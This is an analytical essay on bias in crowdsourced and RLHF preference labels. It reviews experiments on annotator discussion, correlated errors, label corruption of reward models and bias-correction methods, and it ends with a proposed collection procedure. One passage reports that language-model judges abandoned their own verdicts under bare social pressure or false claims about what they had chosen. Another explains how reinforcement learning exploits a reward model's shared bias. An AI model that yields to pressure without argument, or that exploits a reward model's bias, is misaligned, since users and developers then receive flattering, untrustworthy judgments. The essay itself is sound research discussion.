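Two partners who share a bias may not notice it by talking, so a partner with a different perspective should be more useful. Duan, Ho and Yin (2020) tested this idea in *Does Exposure to Diverse Perspectives Mitigate Biases in Crowdwork?*, which reports two experiments with the same two-minute chats.

In the first experiment, workers learned to recognise two styles of computer-generated faces, one with paler skin and darker hair than the other. Half trained on examples that differed most clearly in skin colour, and half on examples that differed most clearly in hair colour, so each group tended to overlook one of the clues. Of the 392 workers who then classified new sets of faces, 116 worked alone. The rest worked in pairs, 78 in which both partners had the same training and 60 in which their training differed.

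Accuracy differed significantly between the three groups (p = 0.040), and workers with partners did better. But workers whose partners had different training were only marginally more accurate than those who worked alone (p = 0.057), and no more accurate than those whose partners had the same training (p = 0.956). A second perspective should have helped most when the faces differed clearly in only one of the two features, but the advantage over working alone was still marginal (p = 0.085). There was no sign of a benefit on the most difficult faces.

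The second experiment used political differences that its 331 workers already had. They decided whether statements about American politics were factual claims or opinions. An earlier survey had found that people are more likely to call a statement factual when it suits their own side. In the experiment, 101 workers answered alone and the rest were paired. In 68 pairs, both workers had the same political leaning, and the other 47 pairs each had a liberal and a conservative.

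Duan and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups overall (p = 0.193), among liberals (p = 0.109), or among conservatives (p = 0.961). The experiment had only 47 mixed pairs, so it could have failed to detect a moderate benefit.

Pairs exchanged few messages, averaging 3.4 per task about the faces and 2.7 per task about the political statements. The logs from the first experiment show that some workers understood what their partner had noticed, while others didn't. Nobody told the pairs whether their final answers were right, so a worker who couldn't follow her partner's reasoning never found out that it had led to the correct answer, and had no reason to listen more carefully next time.

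### Measuring the bias itself

Duan and colleagues used accuracy as their measure of bias. This is reasonable for the faces, where the training had caused the errors they wanted to reduce, but less suitable for the political statements. Suppose that half the statements are factual and that half of each kind suit the worker's side. A worker who labels all the statements that suit their side as factual and the rest as opinions will be right 50% of the time, as will one who guesses at random. If discussion turned the first worker into the second, it would remove a strong political bias without changing accuracy.

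Discussion might also raise accuracy by helping everyone understand the difference between a fact and an opinion, while people still give their own side the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases. To detect this political bias, a researcher would take statements with the same correct answer and compare how often workers call them factual when the statements suit their politics and when they don't.

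Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju, in *LimitBias! Measuring Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments*, propose a way to measure whether workers' opinions influence their labels. Workers first label statements on controversial subjects, such as abortion, as biased or neutral, then say how strongly they agree with a central claim about each subject. If they tend to call statements neutral when they agree with them, their opinions are influencing their labels. The same approach would work for preference labels. Annotators could compare answers to political questions and then give their own views, and researchers could check whether they favour answers that match those views.

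In a 2019 follow-up, the same three researchers found that workers with stronger opinions were more likely to show bias, according to Thebault-Spieker, Venkatagiri and colleagues (2023, *Diverse Perspectives Can Mitigate Political Bias in Crowdsourced Content Moderation*). The follow-up tested three ways to reduce this bias: asking workers to state what they thought others would answer, reminding them that they might be biased, and giving them personalised nudges. None of these requires showing a worker anyone else's label. Predicting other people's answers may still make a worker consider another point of view, and it can't pull her towards a majority that shares her bias.

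### Mixed groups that never meet

Different perspectives can also improve labels when the people who hold them never interact. In the same 2023 paper, Thebault-Spieker and colleagues asked workers to decide, on their own, whether posts from accounts linked to a Russian disinformation campaign were political. The researchers later grouped their labels into teams of two or three.

Individual workers correctly labelled 83–84% of posts from accounts aimed at conservatives, but only 69–73% of posts from accounts aimed at liberals. A majority vote didn't improve these results. The researchers report that accepting a label if even one team member chose it raised accuracy to 92% for posts aimed at liberals and 94% for posts aimed at conservatives when workers used Twitter's official definition of political content. Politically mixed teams had more than twice the odds of a correct label under this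 rule.

Some of the reported figures don't fit that description. If one vote is enough to label a post political, combining votes can only add posts with that label, so teams should find at least as many of the political posts as their average member. Yet the paper reports that individual workers found about two-thirds of them, while teams found only 35–41%. The number of participants is also inconsistent. The paper says 190 of the 627 workers refused consent and were excluded, which leaves 437, but the analysis covers 468. The advantage of mixed teams may be real, but it needs confirmation from another study.

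A developer could use something like a one-vote rule for serious flaws, but not for a choice between two answers, since each answer might get a vote. If one annotator reports that a program deletes the user's files, someone could run the program to check, and the annotator wouldn't have to persuade the others first, even if they all preferred that program.

The same group had earlier designed a system to let workers with different politics influence each other directly. In *PairWise*, Thebault-Spieker, Venkatagiri and colleagues describe a shared screen on which two workers see each other's answers, mouse movements and political leanings while they label. The idea is that people will control their biases if they feel accountable to someone they can see. The experiment was still in progress, so the paper reports no results.

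### When talking to colleagues helps

In the clearest successes, someone who had found the right answer could show others why it was right. In the dog task, workers had a table of the features that distinguish the two breeds, so one partner could point out a feature the other had missed. MicroTalk's workers could cite written guidelines. The political statements also had correct labels, but two strangers with different views had no equally simple way to settle a disagreement in two minutes.

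The successful experiments also collected an independent first label, which may have made people think about the item before they could rely on someone else's answer. When Drapeau and colleagues showed workers arguments for both sides before they gave their first answer, accuracy didn't improve. But an independent first label doesn't guarantee success, since Duan and colleagues collected one too and their experiment didn't succeed.

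The studies compared here used different tasks, workers and payments. None of them randomly assigned people to see only an answer, read an argument or hold a discussion about the same item. Hearing other people's reasons probably explains much of why discussion helped and vote counts did harm, but the evidence doesn't isolate that effect. The evidence is even weaker that partners must have different perspectives, because partners with the same training did just as well in the face experiment.

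Some preference labelling resembles the successful tasks. If one annotator points out that a chatbot's answer gives the wrong date or that its code fails on an empty input, a colleague can check the claim and change her label for a good reason. Annotators who favour long answers would also have a specific fault to weigh against length.

Some disagreements between annotators involve no fact that discussion could uncover. Schaekermann (2018) points out that earlier work on deliberation focused mostly on correct answers and assumed that people could resolve every disagreement. On questions of taste or tone, a confident annotator who persuades her partner may only hide a real difference in what users want.

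## What informed labels do to the reward model, and how to collect them

The reward model is trained only on the labels, not on what annotators saw before they answered. Five matching labels look the same in the data whether five people judged separately or four copied the fifth. Separate judgments are much stronger evidence, and a developer who ignores the difference will trust the reward model too much.

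### What five labels are worth

Averaging works because independent errors partly cancel. If annotators tend to make the same errors, each new label partly repeats the ones before it. Statisticians describe the loss with an effective number of labels:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of labels and ρ is the correlation between annotators' errors. Five labels with ρ = 0.5 count as about 1.7 independent ones. Hiring more people would hardly help, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* applies the formula to 1,000 workers in groups of 200 who share an employer and working conditions. If the correlation within each group is 0.1, their 1,000 labels count as about 48 independent labels. The 0.1 is an illustration, since nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF annotators.

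Showing every annotator the same colleague's label creates this kind of correlation. Suppose five annotators and the colleague each pick the better answer 70% of the time. If each annotator adopts the colleague's label with probability w and otherwise judges independently, the correlation ρ is w².

| Adopt the colleague's label | ρ | Effective number | Two annotators agree | One annotator is right | Majority of five is right |
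|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 5 | 58% | 70% | 84% |
| 40% of the time | 0.16 | 3.0 | 65% | 70% | 78% |
| 71% of the time | 0.5 | 1.7 | 79% | 70% | 71% |

Individual accuracy doesn't change, agreement rises by 21 points, and the majority vote gets worse. A developer who judged the labels by agreement would choose the last row.

Annotators who never see each other's answers can still have correlated errors. In the running example, annotators who favour length are wrong on 62% of pairs in which the longer answer is worse and on 18% of pairs in which it is better. If both kinds of pair are equally common, ρ is about 0.2, so five of these annotators count as fewer than three independent ones. Agreement alone can't reveal this, because annotators also agree when they are all right. Estimating ρ requires a reference standard to identify which labels are wrong.

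### How training exploits a shared bias

The effective number of labels describes how precise their average is, but a precise average can still be wrong if the labels share a bias. Suppose a fifth of the labels come from exhausted annotators, who are 15 percentage points more likely than usual to choose a soothing answer. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* shows that the average then shifts by 3 points, whatever the value of ρ.

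Between two equally good answers, the soothing one now wins 53% of the time instead of 50%, so the reward model scores it 0.12 higher. Reinforcement learning can amplify this small lead. It pushes the language model towards high scores, with a penalty of strength λ for moving away from its original behaviour. At the optimum, a lead of Δr multiplies the odds of the favoured answer over the other by e^(Δr/λ). If λ is 0.1, a lead of 0.12 multiplies those odds by about 3.3.

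The language model can exploit a shared bias by producing more of the feature that the bias favours, which raises its score on almost every prompt. Random errors are harder to exploit because they favour a long answer on one prompt and a short one on the next.

Developers usually test a reward model by comparing its scores with labels they kept out of training. If those labels come from the same annotators as the training labels, they contain the same bias. For example, a reward model that always prefers the longer answer matches 72% of the labels from the annotators who favor longer answers, while a perfect reward model matches only 60%, so the developer would keep the worse model.

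### Whether annotators notice a changed label

Research on choice blindness, the failure to notice that someone has replaced the option you chose, suggests that developers can't recover uninfluenced judgments later by asking annotators what they first thought. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested for choice blindness with actual comparisons of language-model replies.

Fifty people on Prolific each judged 20 pairs from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic. After half of their choices, they saw a page that presented a reply as the one they had selected, and they explained why it was better. Four of those pages secretly showed the reply they had rejected. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four. One participant had chosen an explanation of how Lucifer came to share a name with the planet Venus. The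 participant then saw the rejected reply, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet, and praised it as specific and accurate.

Some of the people who didn't report a swap weren't fooled by it. In 69 cases, the explanation drew on the reply the person had actually chosen, while in 42 it drew on the swapped one and in 71 it was too vague to trace to either. About 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, even if only in a questionnaire afterwards. Some may have suspected a glitch and not bothered to report it. The swaps may also have been hard to notice, because the page showed one reply without its original position and some pairs may have been quite similar. Wu required only that the texts differ by about a tenth of their characters.

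The 91% is therefore not an error rate for preference labels, because the swaps came after the participants' original choices had been recorded. The experiment does show that annotators can't be relied on to catch a mistake in that record, and that an annotator asked to confirm "her" label may fluently defend one she never gave.

Wu also tested whether language models would do better. Fifteen models judged 200 pairs and explained their choices. Wu then calmly told them in a follow-up message that they had made the opposite choice. Nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time. When the models had given only a label, without reasons, four of them accepted the claim significantly more often. The most striking increase was in DeepSeek-R1, from 1.5% to 51.7%.

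Social pressure swayed the models far more than false memories did. In this condition, the message described the model's choice correctly but added that the other response was much better and that the model should reconsider. Among the 13 models with valid results, the median acceptance rate was 91%. The message contained no argument, so the only new information was that somebody disagreed. A developer who replaces annotators with model judges, and shows each judge a user's opinion or another judge's verdict, may get even more copying than from people. However, these models are older than today's leading ones, and newer judges may be less easily swayed.

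### How much corruption a reward model hides

Wu's third experiment tested how bad labels affect reward model training. It randomly swapped the chosen and rejected answers in up to half of HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs, then trained two kinds of reward model on the results. One measure was the reward margin, the average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. The margin halved at a swap rate of 16.3% for DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and 32.6% for Gemma-2-2B (about 2 billion).

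Accuracy on clean test pairs, the measure developers usually watch, fell much more slowly. For DeBERTa, it dropped by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. Accuracy fell less because it depends only on which answer scores higher, and under the Bradley–Terry formula, random swaps at these rates shrink the preferred answer's lead without reversing it. For example, if annotators prefer answer A 88% of the time, its fitted lead is 2. Randomly swapping 30% of the labels reduces A's share to 65% and its lead to about 0.6.

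Accuracy fell by 4.5 points, which is too much to call virtually unchanged, as Wu does. Swapping half of the labels, which leaves no information about preferences in the data, lowered accuracy by 17.4 points. The 4.5-point drop is therefore about a quarter of the drop from losing all of that information. It looks small only because reward models on this dataset start so close to chance.

To test whether swapped labels led to worse answers, Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and had each reward model pick the best. A reward model trained on unswapped labels then scored the picks. With 50% of labels swapped, the picks were no better than random ones, even though the corrupted model's own scores for its picks kept rising as it chose from more answers. Any scoring rule would produce that rise, because adding candidates can't lower the highest score. A rising reward during optimisation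 therefore isn't evidence that the answers are improving.

Random swaps don't closely resemble the errors that outcomes or other people's answers might cause, because those errors follow a pattern. Swapping the pairs with the smallest margins is a closer match, since an unsure annotator has most reason to rely on someone else's answer when the choice is close. Swapping the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins reversed DeBERTa's ranking on 40% of test pairs, twice as many as random swaps at the same rate. Even random swaps can strengthen a bias if the model comes to rely on an easy feature. As Wu randomly swapped more labels, the correlation between scores and length rose from 0.16 to 0.29 at a swap rate of 30%.

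The thresholds shouldn't be treated as safety limits, because they come from one dataset and two small models, and the larger model tolerated twice as much corruption. Wu also didn't run full reinforcement learning. The swaps were added to data that already contained errors, at a rate Wu estimates to be 10–15%. That estimate looks low, given that annotators and researchers agreed on only about 63% of HH-RLHF comparisons. If both groups were equally reliable and made independent errors, each would have been wrong about a quarter of the time.

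### When people know they are training an AI

Almost every paid annotator knows one outcome of her work, which is that an AI system will learn from her answers. Evidence on how this knowledge affects people's choices comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects. If the second player rejects the split, neither gets anything.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, had online participants respond to 24 proposals for splitting $10, some supposedly from people and some from an AI system. A random half also learned that their responses would train an AI that they would meet in a later session. This group rejected more of the unfair offers ($3 or less) than the control group did. Each participant's bonus was 5% of the takings from one randomly drawn round, so turning down $3 cost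 at most 15 cents.

Participants may have rejected unfair offers to get better offers for themselves later. A second experiment with 335 people tested this by having one group train an AI that only other participants would face. That group rejected unfair offers about as often as people training an AI for their own later use, and both groups rejected more of them than the control group did.

Treiman, Ho and Kool extended this to five studies in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024). In *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024), an article from their university, WashU, Ho warns that AI systems will be biased if developers ignore human biases during training. WashU also reports that participants continued the new behaviour after learning that their decisions no longer trained anything.

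Whether the change is a bias or a considered preference depends on what the developer wants the labels to record. If the aim is to predict which offers people accept in ordinary life, the responses of people who think they are training an AI are systematically off, and collecting more of them won't help. If the aim is to find out how people want an AI to behave, their ordinary responses may be the misleading ones, because someone can accept $2 as better than nothing without wanting an AI to offer people $2.

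People's willingness to pay even a little for fairness towards strangers fits the second reading, but it doesn't prove that they thought the choice through. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) had some participants train an AI that would later respond to their own proposals. These participants could earn money by accepting low offers, and doing so would also teach the AI to accept low offers from them. They rejected unfair offers anyway, which Treiman et al. interpret as intuition rather than calculation. The persistence of this behavior after training ended also looks more like habit than a deliberate policy.

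An intuitive response can still express a value that the person would stand by. To find out whether it does, researchers could show people how the trained AI behaves and ask whether they approve. None of these experiments seems to have done this. Participants in the 2023 study didn't know how the AI would learn from their choices, so they had to guess what a rejection would teach it.

None of this involved comparing chatbot answers. But in an experiment on outcome information, strategic labelling could be mistaken for learning, so every group should receive the same explanation of what the labels are for. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) point out in *Opting In?* that asking permission could also bias the data before labelling starts, because people who consent to AI training may differ from those who refuse.

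### Repairing labels after collection

Instead of changing what annotators see, a developer can look for biased labels in a finished dataset. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, estimate what each label does to a reward model's performance on a small set of trusted pairs:

influence of a label = −gᵀH⁻¹h

The vector h measures how the error on that label changes with the reward model's parameters, and g measures the same for the error on the trusted pairs. The matrix H measures how sharply the overall training error curves. A positive result means giving the label slightly more weight would make the model worse on the trusted pairs, so the label is suspect. Computing H⁻¹ exactly is impractical for a model with billions of parameters, so Min and colleagues approximate it.

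They tested the method on 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF after flipping some labels to favour longer or more sycophantic answers. Given one flipped and one unflipped label, the method ranked the flipped one as more suspect 80% of the time for length and 71% for sycophancy. Other ways of scoring labels reached about 60%, and guessing would give 50%. As few as 50 trusted pairs were enough, but they had to resemble the training data. With trusted pairs from a different dataset, the figure fell to 62%.

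Human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most suspect original labels to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random. This makes suspect labels good candidates for rechecking, but flipping them automatically is a bad idea, because it would fix 47 labels and break the 38 that the reviewers judged to be right. The reviewers judged the other 15 to be ties.

The choice of trusted pairs also affects which preferences count as biased. For length bias, Min and colleagues used pairs in which the helpful answer was also the concise one. Such a set is good for finding labels that reward padding, but it will also make labels that correctly favour a thorough answer look suspect. Correcting labels with it could replace a bias towards length with a bias towards brevity.

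Min and colleagues suggest another use, in feedback to annotators. They simulated an expert and a novice who gave different weights to correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Adjusting the novice's weights according to which labels had helped or hurt raised the agreement between the two by about 16 percentage points. Nobody has tried this on a person yet, but in principle researchers could use the method to tell a real annotator that she gives too much weight to verbosity. Cue-learning studies found that kind of explanation more useful than feedback on outcomes alone.

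Checking labels one by one is slow, and a developer could simply trust the doubtful ones less. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, add a factor β to the Bradley–Terry formula, so that the chance of choosing A becomes σ(βΔr). A low β means that the choice reveals little about quality. Developers normally use one value for all labels, but here a language model first estimates the probability D that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias, and then:

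β = σ(k(θ − D))

The threshold θ sets the value of D at which distrust of a label begins, and k sets how abruptly that distrust grows as D rises. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a label with D = 0.2 gets a β of 0.95, and one with D = 0.8 gets 0.05.

Horter and colleagues tried this on test questions about known reasoning errors, such as the gambler's fallacy. They generated the labels themselves so that the biased answer won three times out of four. On the larger of their two datasets, a 7-billion-parameter model chose the correct answer 42% of the time before training. Ordinary training on the biased labels cut this to 2%, while training with variable β raised it to 68%. Other fixed values of β did just as badly, as expected, because a constant factor rescales all the scores without changing their order.

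These gains are impressive, but much of the improvement depended on how accurately the language model that estimates D could identify each bias. For the 21 kinds of bias that it identified with over 85% accuracy, the correct-answer rate ended more than 80 points above the rate with ordinary training. For the four on which it was close to guessing, the gain was at most one point. Horter and colleagues also relied on a reference standard. They used 20 annotated examples of each bias to detect when the model's verdicts were systematically backwards, and chose k and θ using known correct answers. If a model can recognise the biased answer that reliably, a developer could train on its verdicts instead of the human labels. The main experiments compare variable β with fixed and random values, not with that simpler alternative.

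They acknowledge that letting a language model overrule what people explicitly chose risks paternalism, but say they do it only where decades of psychological experiments have shown people to be less rational. That defence is reasonable for the gambler's fallacy, but it doesn't justify discounting someone's preference for a warm tone.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* suggests that annotators who spend hours with distressing material may come to prefer answers that offer instant, unconditional validation and delay practical advice. It proposes an audit that gives a model 200 prompts, 50 each about trauma, loneliness, neutral facts and ambiguous safety cases. If the training labels carried this bias, the model should be especially quick to validate on the distressing prompts and behave normally on the neutral ones. A chatbot designed to be comforting would show much the same pattern,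 so the audit can't identify the cause without records of who labelled what, and when. The paper reports no results yet, and its most useful lesson for now is to keep those records.

All three approaches begin after any influence has already affected the labels. If annotators saw a vote count before they answered, no later analysis can recover what each would have said without it.

### A collection procedure

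A developer could use the following procedure to test whether outcome or social information reduces bias, and still have usable labels whatever the result.

1. Choose the reference standard before collecting anything, and apply it to a subset of pairs. Balance these for length and any other suspected bias, as with test questions. Choosing the standard afterwards would make it easy to pick one that flatters the result. It should also be independent of the information on display. An annotator who sees a program crash will naturally match a standard based on that same crash, so score programs on many runs instead.

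2. Record an independent first label for every pair. Annotators can't reliably reconstruct it later, and it is the only label that owes nothing to luck, a majority or a persuasive colleague.

3. Randomly assign annotators to what they see next. One group sees an outcome, a second sees a vote count and a third reads a colleague's argument. A fourth gets only a reminder to consider long-term effects, and a control group just looks again. The control group is essential because people change many of their labels on a second look anyway. Assign whole annotators rather than single pairs, since a lesson from one pair may affect the next, and give every group the same pairs.

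4. Take all social information from first labels, never from revised ones. Otherwise an early mistake can spread from person to person, and the effective number of labels shrinks with each round. Test the display on a few people first, since even harmless-looking tags may bring out stereotypes.

5. Keep both labels, along with what the annotator saw and when. The second label may turn out to be worse, and a developer who has overwritten the first can't go back. Don't count the two as separate votes, because one person's labels for the same pair share most of their errors.

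6. Score both labels on the reference pairs, separately for pairs in which the usual bias leads to the right answer and pairs in which it leads to the wrong one. An overall average can hide an improvement on one kind behind a loss on the other.

7. Train one reward model on each group's second labels and one on the first labels, using the same pairs and the same number of labels, and repeat each run with several random seeds. Then train language models with them and test everything on new reference pairs. Labels that look better can still produce a worse reward model, as happened in the delivery game.

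Some of the reference pairs can also serve as the trusted set for influence functions, as long as the developer doesn't use the same pairs to measure success.

### The comparison that would show less bias

We can estimate the bias term b for length directly from the reference pairs. The estimate is the average of two log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of pairs in which annotators choose the longer answer. One uses pairs where the longer answer is worse, and the other uses pairs where it is better. If the gaps in quality and length are about the same in both kinds of pair, quality shifts the two log-odds by about the same amount in opposite directions, so its effect cancels in the average and leaves b.

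The table applies this to the annotators who favour length. The second row assumes they see the verdict of a panel of 25 and adopt it 40% of the time. The third assumes each annotator reads a different argument against her first choice. Right arguments persuade 40% of readers, and wrong ones persuade 10%.

| Labels | Choose the longer answer when it is worse | Choose it when it is better | All errors | Estimated b | Two annotators agree |
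|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First labels | 62% | 82% | 40% | 1.0 | 62% |
| After a panel's verdict | 73% | 89% | 42% | 1.5 | 72% |
| After arguments | 41% | 81% | 30% | 0.5 | 60% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% |

Agreement is a misleading measure of bias in both informed groups. It rises by 10 points when the panel's verdict makes the bias worse and falls by 2 points when arguments halve the bias. The last row shows why b isn't enough on its own, since bored annotators who click at random have no bias towards length but don't produce useful labels.

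Evidence of reduced bias would therefore have three parts. The informed group's second labels should have a lower b than the control group's, with no more errors overall. The reward model trained on them should have a smaller length bias on new reference pairs. The final language model should give better answers by the reference standard, not just higher-scoring ones. Liang and colleagues made this third kind of comparison for hindsight simulation, but with labels from a language model.

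Such a study would be affordable. If labels were independent, an 80% chance of detecting a fall in b from 1.0 to about 0.5 would take roughly 200 labels on each kind of pair in each group, or 400 per group. But labels from the same person aren't independent, because she brings her own habits to every pair. If each annotator labels 20 reference pairs and her errors have a correlation of 0.1, the requirement rises to nearly 1,200 labels per group by the formula for the effective number, or about 60 people.

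For questions of taste, b is undefined until the developer decides which features shouldn't count. The procedure can still measure how much each kind of information changes people's choices, and whether it changes everyone's choices or only those of people in the minority. If most of the change is towards the majority's choice, the first labels are the better record of what different users want.
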